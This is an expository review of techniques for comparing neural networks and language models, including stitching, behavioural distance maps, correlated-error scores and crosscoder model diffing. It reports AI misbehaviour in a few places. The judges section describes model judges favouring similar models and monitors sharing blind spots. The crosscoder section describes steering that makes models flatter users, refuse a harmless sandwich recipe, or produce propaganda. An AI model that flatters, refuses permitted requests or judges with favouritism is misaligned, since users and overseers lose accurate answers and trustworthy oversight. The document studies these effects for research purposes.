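This is the most direct answer so far to Smith and colleagues' criticism, but a low score doesn't prove that two networks use different cues, because the score also falls for networks that differ only in their starting weights. Part of the fall may come from how the receiver responds to pictures that look nothing like its training data. All the experiments used image classifiers. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check the score against.

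### Stitching in both directions

A stitch from A to B can work when one from B to A does not. Suppose digits appear in ten random colours, and the task is to name both the digit and the colour. A represents both and is always right. B represents only the digit, so it has to guess the colour and scores 10%. Stitching A into B gives 10%, which matches B's own accuracy. Stitching B into A also gives 10%, but A scores 100% on its own.

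Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore take the lower of the two ratios, here 0.1, as the score. They call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task with answer Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which means that once we know either representation, the other tells us nothing more about the answer. They proved that this holds exactly when perfect stitches exist in both directions, provided that the stitches can be any function and each receiver makes the best possible use of its own representation. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, they found that stitching was often much better in one direction than in the other.

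Two-way stitching still can't distinguish networks that use different cues if those cues always occur together. If every 0 is red, a network that represents only colour and one that represents only shape carry the same information about the label, so they count as similar under this definition. Distinguishing them requires pictures in which colour and shape indicate different digits. Smith and colleagues also stitched their digit network into the colour network, and at some layers the result performed better than the colour network alone.

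Whether two networks count as similar also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega showed that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but not the other way round. Networks that looked different when sorting pictures into 100 classes often looked alike when those classes were merged into 20 groups.

### Swapping part of the activations

A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations at the join, so it can succeed with only one working pattern per answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) sets a harder test by replacing only part of the activations. It learns a rotation for each network that separates the part that affects behaviour from the rest, then swaps that part between networks and checks whether the behaviour changes as it should.

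For example, suppose two networks read a row of symbols and must then produce one response per symbol. After rotation, the first network's activations are (3, 0.7), where 3 is the count and 0.7 has no effect on its behaviour. The second network's are (5, −0.2). Putting the first network's count into the second gives (3, −0.2). If both networks use the count in the same way, the second should now produce three responses instead of five. The swap has to work in both directions, and also between two inputs to the same network, which makes the method less likely to rely on irrelevant activity.

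Grant used this method on small networks trained to count. Some were recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a memory forward. For one type of recurrent network, the swaps needed about four dimensions, while an ordinary stitch was nearly perfect with only two. The similarity scores CKA and RSA suggested that recurrent networks and Transformers were considerably similar, but swapping activations between them mostly failed. This fits earlier work showing that the Transformers recompute the count at every step, while the recurrent networks store it.

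In a more practical test, Grant compared language models fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones, so the test is at most a first step towards diagnosing an unknown model.

Swapping tests how activations contribute to behaviour, which is closer to what we want to know than whether a stitch exists. But it doesn't necessarily show which cue in the input the activations came from. If the colour network and the digit network both had ten equally spaced clusters, a rotation could line them up, and swapping a colour's activations for a digit's would change the answer exactly as expected.

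### How powerful can the map be?

All of these methods restrict the map between the networks, and without some restriction the comparison would be worthless. Suppose a sender never gives two different inputs the same activations. Then we can define a map that works as a lookup table, sending the sender's activations for each input to the receiver's activations for that input. This map matches the receiver perfectly whatever either network has learned, even if the sender is untrained.

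*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, in which researchers claim that a network implements an algorithm if changing its activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps between activations and variables are unrestricted. The paper also reports nonlinear maps that perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, even though the models could not do that task.

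Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but networks may encode some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would then miss a real correspondence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these two risks. The complexity of the map required is a partial guide, since they found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed. A similarity claim should at least state which maps were allowed, because in Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, the similarity of representations always rose as the allowed maps expanded from rotations to rotations with scaling, and then to all affine maps.

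Even an affine map can be too powerful if there are few things to match. Ten tight clusters behave much like ten points, and an affine map from a layer with hundreds of units can usually send ten points anywhere. Comparing with an untrained sender doesn't rule this out, because an untrained sender doesn't group its inputs by class. Even ImageNet's 1,000 classes are fewer than the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, the network in Smith and colleagues' larger tests. Stitching should therefore be more informative when the receiver has to make far more distinctions than the sender has units, as when a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next fragments of text.

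## What does a network's distance from others in behaviour tell us?

Similarity scores, translation and stitching all need access to the networks' activations. A behavioural distance compares only the networks' outputs on a probe set, so it doesn't require matching units or training a map between the networks. Some versions work even for models available only through a chat window.

### A map of a thousand language models

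*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* compares 1,018 openly available language models, most with between 1 and 13 billion weights. The probe set is 10,000 short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each model assigns a probability to each passage, and the logarithms of these probabilities form a list of 10,000 numbers. The paper compares two models by subtracting one list from the other and taking the variance of the differences. This variance is approximately twice the KL divergence between the models.

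Suppose the differences on four texts are 1, 0, 2 and 1 nats. (A difference of one nat means the first model gives the text about 2.7 times as much probability as the second.) The mean is 1, the deviations are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and the variance is 2/4 = 0.5. The KL divergence is therefore about half of that, or 0.25 nats.

It may seem odd that a variance can stand in for the KL divergence, which is defined as an average. For models p and q, it is the average of d = log p − log q over texts that p itself would write. Since q equals p times e⁻ᵈ, and q's probabilities must add up to 1, the average of e⁻ᵈ over p's texts is exactly 1. When d is small, e⁻ᵈ is close to 1 − d + d²/2, so

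average of d ≈ ½ × average of d².

The left side is the KL divergence. The right side is half the variance, because the square of the average is negligible when d is small. The last step replaces texts sampled from p with passages from the Pile, which is reasonable if both models are close to the distribution the passages came from.

On passages from elsewhere, the average of d is no longer the KL divergence. It shows only which model predicts those passages better, and taking the variance removes it. If the first model gave all four texts exactly one nat more than the second, the variance would be zero despite that gap. The map therefore keeps each model's mean log-likelihood as a separate coordinate. The squared distance between the original lists is exactly the sum of a part from the variance and a part from the difference in mean log-likelihood. In the example, the squared distance is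 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6, of which 4 × 0.5 = 2 comes from the variance and 4 × 1² = 4 from the difference in means.

A model's mean log-likelihood on a set of passages helps to detect leaked training data. Models trained on the Pile had a higher mean than expected from their benchmark scores, presumably because they had already seen many of the passages.

Real differences between models are not small, so the approximation needs checking. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extended the method to the probabilities of answers given a prompt, and compared its estimates with KL divergences computed from answers the models had written. The rank correlation was 0.94 for pairs among eight models and 0.83 for pairs among 24. The method is therefore fairly reliable for ranking distances, but their exact sizes call for more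 caution.

The map also gives some idea of how many reference networks are needed. Although each model has 10,000 coordinates, 42 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the models and 82 account for 95%. The distance is Euclidean by construction, so the rule for anchors applies. 83 reference models in general position would therefore fix a model's place in those 82 dimensions. But a trait that sets one model apart from all the others could easily lie in the remaining 5%, and a new kind of model could add dimensions.

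### What counts as a large distance?

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured the distances that many kinds of change produce between language models, using the same passages throughout. They divided each distance by the length of the text to get bits per byte, where one byte is roughly one letter. All the figures below except the first are medians.

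| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random seed | About 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type, such as two Llama-2 models | 0.95 |
| Two models picked from all types | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changed behaviour by about as much as rounding the weights to save memory, so we can't tell from the distance alone whether someone has fine-tuned a model or only rounded its weights. The direction of the change is more informative. When Kishino and colleagues rounded the weights of eight Llama-2 models, all eight moved in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The average was 0.67 for models picked from all families.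 To find the direction, we need coordinates or distances to several reference models rather than one.

Behaviour also settles while the weights are still moving. Late in the training of the Pythia models, the squared distance between the current weights and those at an earlier step grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance in behaviour grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the squared distance by about 10 for the weights and about 1.6 for behaviour. Much of the later movement in the weights made little difference to the output, at least on these passages.

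### When only the answers are available

Many companies don't release the probabilities that the map requires. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a method that needs only written answers:

1. Put the same questions to every model.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with a text embedding model. If a model answers a question several times, average the vectors.
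3. Stack each model's vectors into a table, with one row per question, and compute the straight-line distance between every two tables.
4. Turn these distances into coordinates with multidimensional scaling, the method that produced the map of Swiss cities.

The resulting map is called the data kernel perspective space. How many answers it requires is partly an open question. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* proves that the estimated coordinates approach the true ones if the number of repeated answers grows faster than the square of the number of models. Meeting that condition for a large collection would take a great many answers, but Helm and colleagues obtained useful predictions by asking each question only once.

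They found that the choice of questions matters a great deal. In one experiment, they fine-tuned 50 copies of a Llama model on questions and answers from a public website. The training data for half of the copies included some material on politics, which stood in for sensitive information. With ten questions about politics, the two groups separated clearly on the map. It took about 50 questions on unrelated topics to classify the models equally well.

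Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a formula from population genetics, where it compares how common the variants of each gene are in two populations. The genes become openings of sentences and the variants become continuations. If p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that two models continue an opening with t, their similarity is

S = Σ p(t)q(t) / √(Σ p(t)² × Σ q(t)²),

where each sum runs over all openings and continuations. The distance is −log S. Suppose there is only one opening, "I like", which the first model continues with "chocolate" 80% of the time and "ice cream" 20% of the time. For the second model the figures are 60% and 40%. Then S = 0.56/0.595, or about 0.94, and the distance is 0.06.

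The openings must be neither too easy nor too hard to continue. Almost every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so that opening can't distinguish them. Models also split text into different fragments, and one may produce "Biden" in a single step where another produces "Bi" and then "den". Yax and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the first four characters of each continuation.

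One study compared models using 128 openings and 32 continuations of each. It then built family trees from the distances between models, using an algorithm that biologists use for species. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B, whose history is public, the tree matched the true one. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, the trees mostly grouped models by family. Comparisons of chat models are less reliable because companies' software adds hidden text to each prompt, so the models don't continue quite the same opening.

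Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, point out that four characters carry little information about a whole sentence. They gave 305 models 600 prompts from six standard datasets, embedded the full answers, and joined each model's 600 vectors into one long vector. They then multiplied it by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that such a random projection nearly preserves all the distances among K points if it keeps enough dimensions, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of K.

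To test whether the short vectors reveal ancestry, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, which they assumed to be unrelated. A classifier using their vectors ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99% of the time. The figure was 79% for a classifier using PhyloLM distances and 61% for the rule that models from the same organization are related. Each test used only about 33 pairs. Most random pairs probably came from quite different families, which made the task easier than settling a dispute about where a model came from.

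Prompts made of random words worked just as well. Ancestry seems to affect nearly everything a model writes, so almost any probe set reveals it. Exposure to a particular kind of training data is much easier to miss, as the experiment with political questions showed. Some behaviours appear even more rarely.

### Do the coordinates belong to the model?

Wu and colleagues criticize an earlier method, EmbedLLM, which learns coordinates for a fixed set of models from their results on many questions. Adding a model requires retraining, which can change the coordinates of all the others even though those models have not changed. Wu and colleagues argue that the coordinates therefore can't be an intrinsic property of each model.

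Multidimensional scaling has a milder form of this problem. Suppose two models are 2 units apart. The method centres its map on the average position, so it places them at −1 and 1. If a third model is added on the same line, 4 units beyond the second, the three positions become −2.67, −0.67 and 3.33. Both old models have moved, but they are still 2 units apart. Keeping the old map fixed and placing each new model on it avoids this movement but loses some accuracy.

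So the criticism applies to coordinates fitted to a whole collection, not to relational descriptions in general. If we describe a network by its distances to P and Q and then add R to the reference set, the description gains a third distance and the first two stay the same. But any statement about a network's place in the collection, such as that it is unusual or that P is its nearest neighbour, does depend on which other networks are included.

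Wu and colleagues' own vectors avoid the problem because each is an intrinsic description, computed from only one model's answers. The vectors are comparable because they all use the same prompts, embedding model and random matrix. But they still depend on the probe set. When Wu and colleagues computed the distances twice, with questions from different datasets, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78.

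### Predicting a score is not measuring it

Models that are close together on these maps tend to have similar abilities. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* used the coordinates of 996 models to predict their scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. It fitted a linear formula to four fifths of the models and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every model had been in the test group. The predicted and actual averages over the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.976.

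This number is less impressive than it looks, because many of the models were closely related. One was practically identical to Llama-3-8B, at a distance of 0.003 nats per passage. If one model of such a pair is used for fitting, predicting the other's score is little more than repeating the first model's score.

Yax and colleagues ran a stricter test on the same six benchmarks. They fitted a formula to all but one family of models, then predicted the scores of the family they had left out. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, and the predictions explained about half of the variation in scores. The test also used fewer models and a cruder distance, so the drop from 0.976 may not be due entirely to removing related models. Still, 0.68 is the better guide to how well scores can be predicted for a model from an unfamiliar family.

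A simple calculation shows why prediction gets harder with distance. Suppose we know that model B answers 60% of a test correctly, and that model A gives the same answer as B on 95% of the questions. A's score must then be between 55% and 65%, since the two differ on only 5% of the test. If A agrees with B on only half of the questions, A's score could be anything from 10% to 90%. This is the triangle inequality again. The answer key acts as a third "network" that is always right, and a model's error rate is its distance from the key. Measuring a capability means comparing the model with the key directly. Predicting it means going through other models that someone has already compared with the key, and the route is only useful if one of them is close. (The maps don't even have this guarantee, because they use different texts from the benchmarks they predict.)

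Some models have no close neighbour. The coding model codegemma-2b is 2.46 bits per byte from the nearest of the other 1,017 models, further than the 2.2 that Kishino and colleagues found for typical pairs drawn from all types. Predicting its score by copying the nearest neighbour's would still produce a number, with no indication that the neighbour is a poor match. Such a prediction can also never exceed the best score in the reference set. A fitted formula can, but there are no models with scores that high to show whether the formula still holds. This matters most for a new model stronger than all earlier ones, where an accurate prediction would be most useful.

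The main advantage of prediction is that it takes less computation than running the benchmarks. Yax and colleagues estimate that their method processes about a tenth as much text as MMLU, the largest of them. Prediction is therefore a good way to sort through thousands of small models, but it's a poor way to decide whether a particular model can do something dangerous.

A model's position on the map can predict more than test scores. Helm and colleagues estimated the toxicity of 58 models (how hateful their continuations of provocative prompts were) by giving each model the score of its nearest neighbour. With enough prompts, this was more accurate than averaging the scores of the models each one was fine-tuned or merged from and those of its descendants. However, the prompts came from the toxicity test itself, so the same answers could have been scored directly. The method's advantage is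 that it uses fewer prompts.

Coordinates can also help choose a model for each question. Wu and colleagues used their coordinates to send each question to the model that seemed most likely to answer it correctly. They got 67% right, compared with 61% for always using the best single model.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a raw count of agreements says little about what else they have in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this. It has the form

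CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, it is

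a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term covers cases where both networks are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

If two models are always certain of their answers and each gets 80 out of 100 four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they miss the same 20 questions and choose the same wrong option on 15 of them, they agree on 95 questions and CAPA is 0.297/0.347, or about 0.86. If they miss entirely different questions, they agree on only 60 and CAPA is −0.15, even though their test scores are the same as in the first case.

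Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in three other sets of 349, 71 and 20 models. It also reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Such a close match suggests a connection between the two models, although their developers have not announced one.

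One weakness of CAPA is its assumption that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option. If it attracts nine out of ten wrong answers, two unrelated models that both miss the question will agree more than 80% of the time, while under CAPA's assumption the rate would be one third. Some of the measured similarity may therefore come from the questions rather than the models. This could even explain why similarity rises with accuracy, if strong models miss mainly the questions with tempting options. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence against that explanation.

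Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting options. When they compare two of their 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They then ask whether the distance between two models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts predicts their shared mistakes. They measure this distance with file compression. If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together, the distance is (180 − 100)/120, or about 0.67. Answers that share phrases and structure compress better together, which makes the distance smaller. Tieman and Markou also subtract the distance expected from the length of the answers and the letters in them.

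Pairs of models separated by a larger compression distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once compression distance was held fixed. So we can learn a little about where a model will fail from how it writes.

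### Judges, juries and second opinions

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or monitor another, and similarity between the two can distort the result. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

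All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Using a judge from a different company is therefore not enough to rule out favouritism. The experiment doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities. A plausible mechanism is that a judge is unlikely to detect a mistake it would make itself.

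Asking several models and taking the majority answer has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

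It seems natural to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

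With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.36, this is 0.04 + 0.058, or about 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to about 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 0.15 and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to about 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they used a simple linear readout to get models' verdicts from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of readout, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model can therefore be more useful than a more different one. This is a mild objection to choosing monitors by behavioural distance alone. However, Tieman and Markou got about a tenth fewer wrong answers from groups of five models selected for diversity than from equally capable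 groups.

All of these error rates depend on an answer key. Without one, agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong, so distances between models cannot by themselves establish that any of them is accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution. They presented claims in pairs of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one as well. The check then detects 6 of the 10 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts only the false claim, and so doesn't contradict itself. For models trained to be consistent, the check finds almost no shared errors,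 however many there are.

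## Which internal features do two networks share, and which belong to one alone?

A behavioural distance can show that two networks differ, but not what the differences are. To list them, researchers compare the networks' features.

They usually find the features of a single network with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. If a layer produces the activations h, the autoencoder approximates them as

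h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a fixed shift. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and it can have many more entries than the layer has units. For example, a layer of two units has room for three features: cats at (1, 0), dogs at (0, 1) and lorries at (−0.6, −0.8). If a text about lorries produces (−1.2, −1.6), the dictionary rebuilds this as twice the lorry direction.

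Two common methods keep the number of active features low. An L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the total strength of all active features. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch.

### One list for two networks

If we train a separate dictionary for each network, we don't know which entries correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to avoid this problem. Two networks, A and B, process the same input. The crosscoder computes one set of strengths from both networks' activations, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each:

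A's activations ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ + bᴬ and B's activations ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴮ + bᴮ.

Training makes the sum of the two errors as small as possible while keeping few features active. Each feature has a single strength fⱼ but two directions, one for each network. If a feature helps to rebuild only A, its direction in B should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore classify features by their relative decoder norm,

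Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. They count a feature as exclusive to A if Δ is at least 0.9, exclusive to B if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.98 | Exclusive to A |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Shared |
| R | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | None |
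| S | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | Exclusive to B |

Whether a feature like R counts as shared or exclusive depends on the rule we use. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) counts everything above 0.7 as exclusive, which would include R. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the length in A by the sum of the two lengths. R then scores 0.71, which counts as shared under the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 used in that paper's synthetic tests.

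### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues compared the base version of the language model Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat. They found two ways an L1 penalty can make a feature that both models have look exclusive to the chat model.

Complete shrinkage can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature contributes an amount a to a network's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount c of it. With a penalty of λ per unit reconstructed, the loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = a − λ/2, or at c = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model is reconstructed as 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed as 0. Δ is then exactly 1, although the feature is present in both models.

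The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder lists the same concept more than once. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models. A single shared entry with strength f adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two exclusive entries, one for each model, add f × 1 + f × 1, which is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found evidence of this in pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

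BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, and it limits the number of active features, which discourages using two features for a concept when one would be enough.

To test this, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model. They found the multiple of the feature that best fitted the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder classed as chat-only failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

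The features that passed also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ and split them in half. Near the start of a reply, the higher-Δ half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not identify the features that had the most effect on this gap. The chat-only BatchTopK features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

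This better list was still incomplete. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the crosscoder's features did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that fine-tuning has made active in new circumstances.

### How different features can look shared

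The crosscoder's loss also creates an opposite bias, towards shared features, because an entry that helps to rebuild both networks usually reduces the total error more than an entry that helps with only one. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic tests, crosscoders learned concepts shared by both networks before concepts found in only one. The exclusive features that do emerge can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

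Δ depends only on the lengths of the two directions, so a feature counts as "shared" if its activity across the inputs helps to reconstruct both networks' activations. In the coloured digits from the stitching experiments, every 0 was red, so a feature active on red zeros could help to reconstruct the activations of both a network that represents colour and one that represents shape.

Chaudhari and colleagues suspected that many of their shared features were not really shared. They compared two small language models that they had trained from scratch on scientific papers, code and stories. One was dense, so it used the whole network for every input, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each input through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. They concluded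 that the standard method overestimates what very different networks have in common.

The cosines are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. The coordinates of separately trained networks don't correspond, so features with the same meaning could easily have unrelated directions. In the earlier translation example, the two positions of the same sentence, (3, 4) and (−8, 6), have a cosine of exactly 0. A low cosine would be stronger evidence for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because they start with the same coordinates.

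Chaudhari and colleagues then used a modified crosscoder, which sets aside a group of features that must have the same direction in both networks. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. Many shared features outside the set-aside group still had dissimilar directions, and some had opposite ones. The difference between the two exclusive counts is tentative, because the values of Δ did not form three clear groups, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, and nobody has yet checked what the features mean.

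### Reserving places for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed the bias towards shared features by changing the crosscoder's design. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides its 131,072 features into three groups before training, so that 5% can rebuild only A, 5% can rebuild only B, and 90% can rebuild both. Errors in rebuilding B don't affect the features reserved for A, so training doesn't push those features to become shared.

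Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to A and 51 only to B. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. But it generally also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts listed as exclusive, while others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Nobody has a list of the true features of real networks, so an equivalent error rate can't be calculated for them.

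Researchers also choose the number of reserved features. Training pushes a crosscoder with 6,554 features reserved for each network to use them all, whether the networks differ in ten ways or ten thousand, so we can't use the count to measure how different two networks are.

### Differences between models from different makers

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the method to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Because the models split text differently, they compared activations only at points where both models had just finished the same stretch of text. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

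They also checked that the shared features corresponded across the two models. They started with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They then took the ten shared features most similar to it, combined those features' Qwen directions, and added the result to Qwen's activations. This made Qwen flatter its users in a very similar way.

To see what the exclusive features did, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to a model's activations as it generated text. A negative multiple weakens the feature.

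| Model | Feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answer about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses | More truthful answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts at protected text, mostly invented |
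| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

For the Qwen and Llama features, the researchers repeated the test on 30 prompts and had another language model rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The copyright feature is probably the best evidence for the method, because the researchers had not known about that behaviour beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features.

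These examples are the best of a much larger set. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected them by screening automatic descriptions for worrying content and then testing the candidates. They say that most of the supposedly exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screen. Finding a model's hidden aims this way would be harder still, and a trait that both models have would not appear among the exclusive features.

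They also measured exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered the second model with the result. A language model then rated how similar the effects were in the two models. All the features in the table got the highest exclusivity score, but so did a feature that made Llama talk about floating islands. Its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably does represent floating islands, and the linear map may have translated an unusual direction badly.

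Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity concerns a representation, not a concept. Llama may have learned what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is without having a single direction that makes its text express that alignment.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

Before attributing a difference in features to the networks, we need to know how much sparse autoencoders' dictionaries differ when the network is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features one to one across each pair of autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that reconstructs it.

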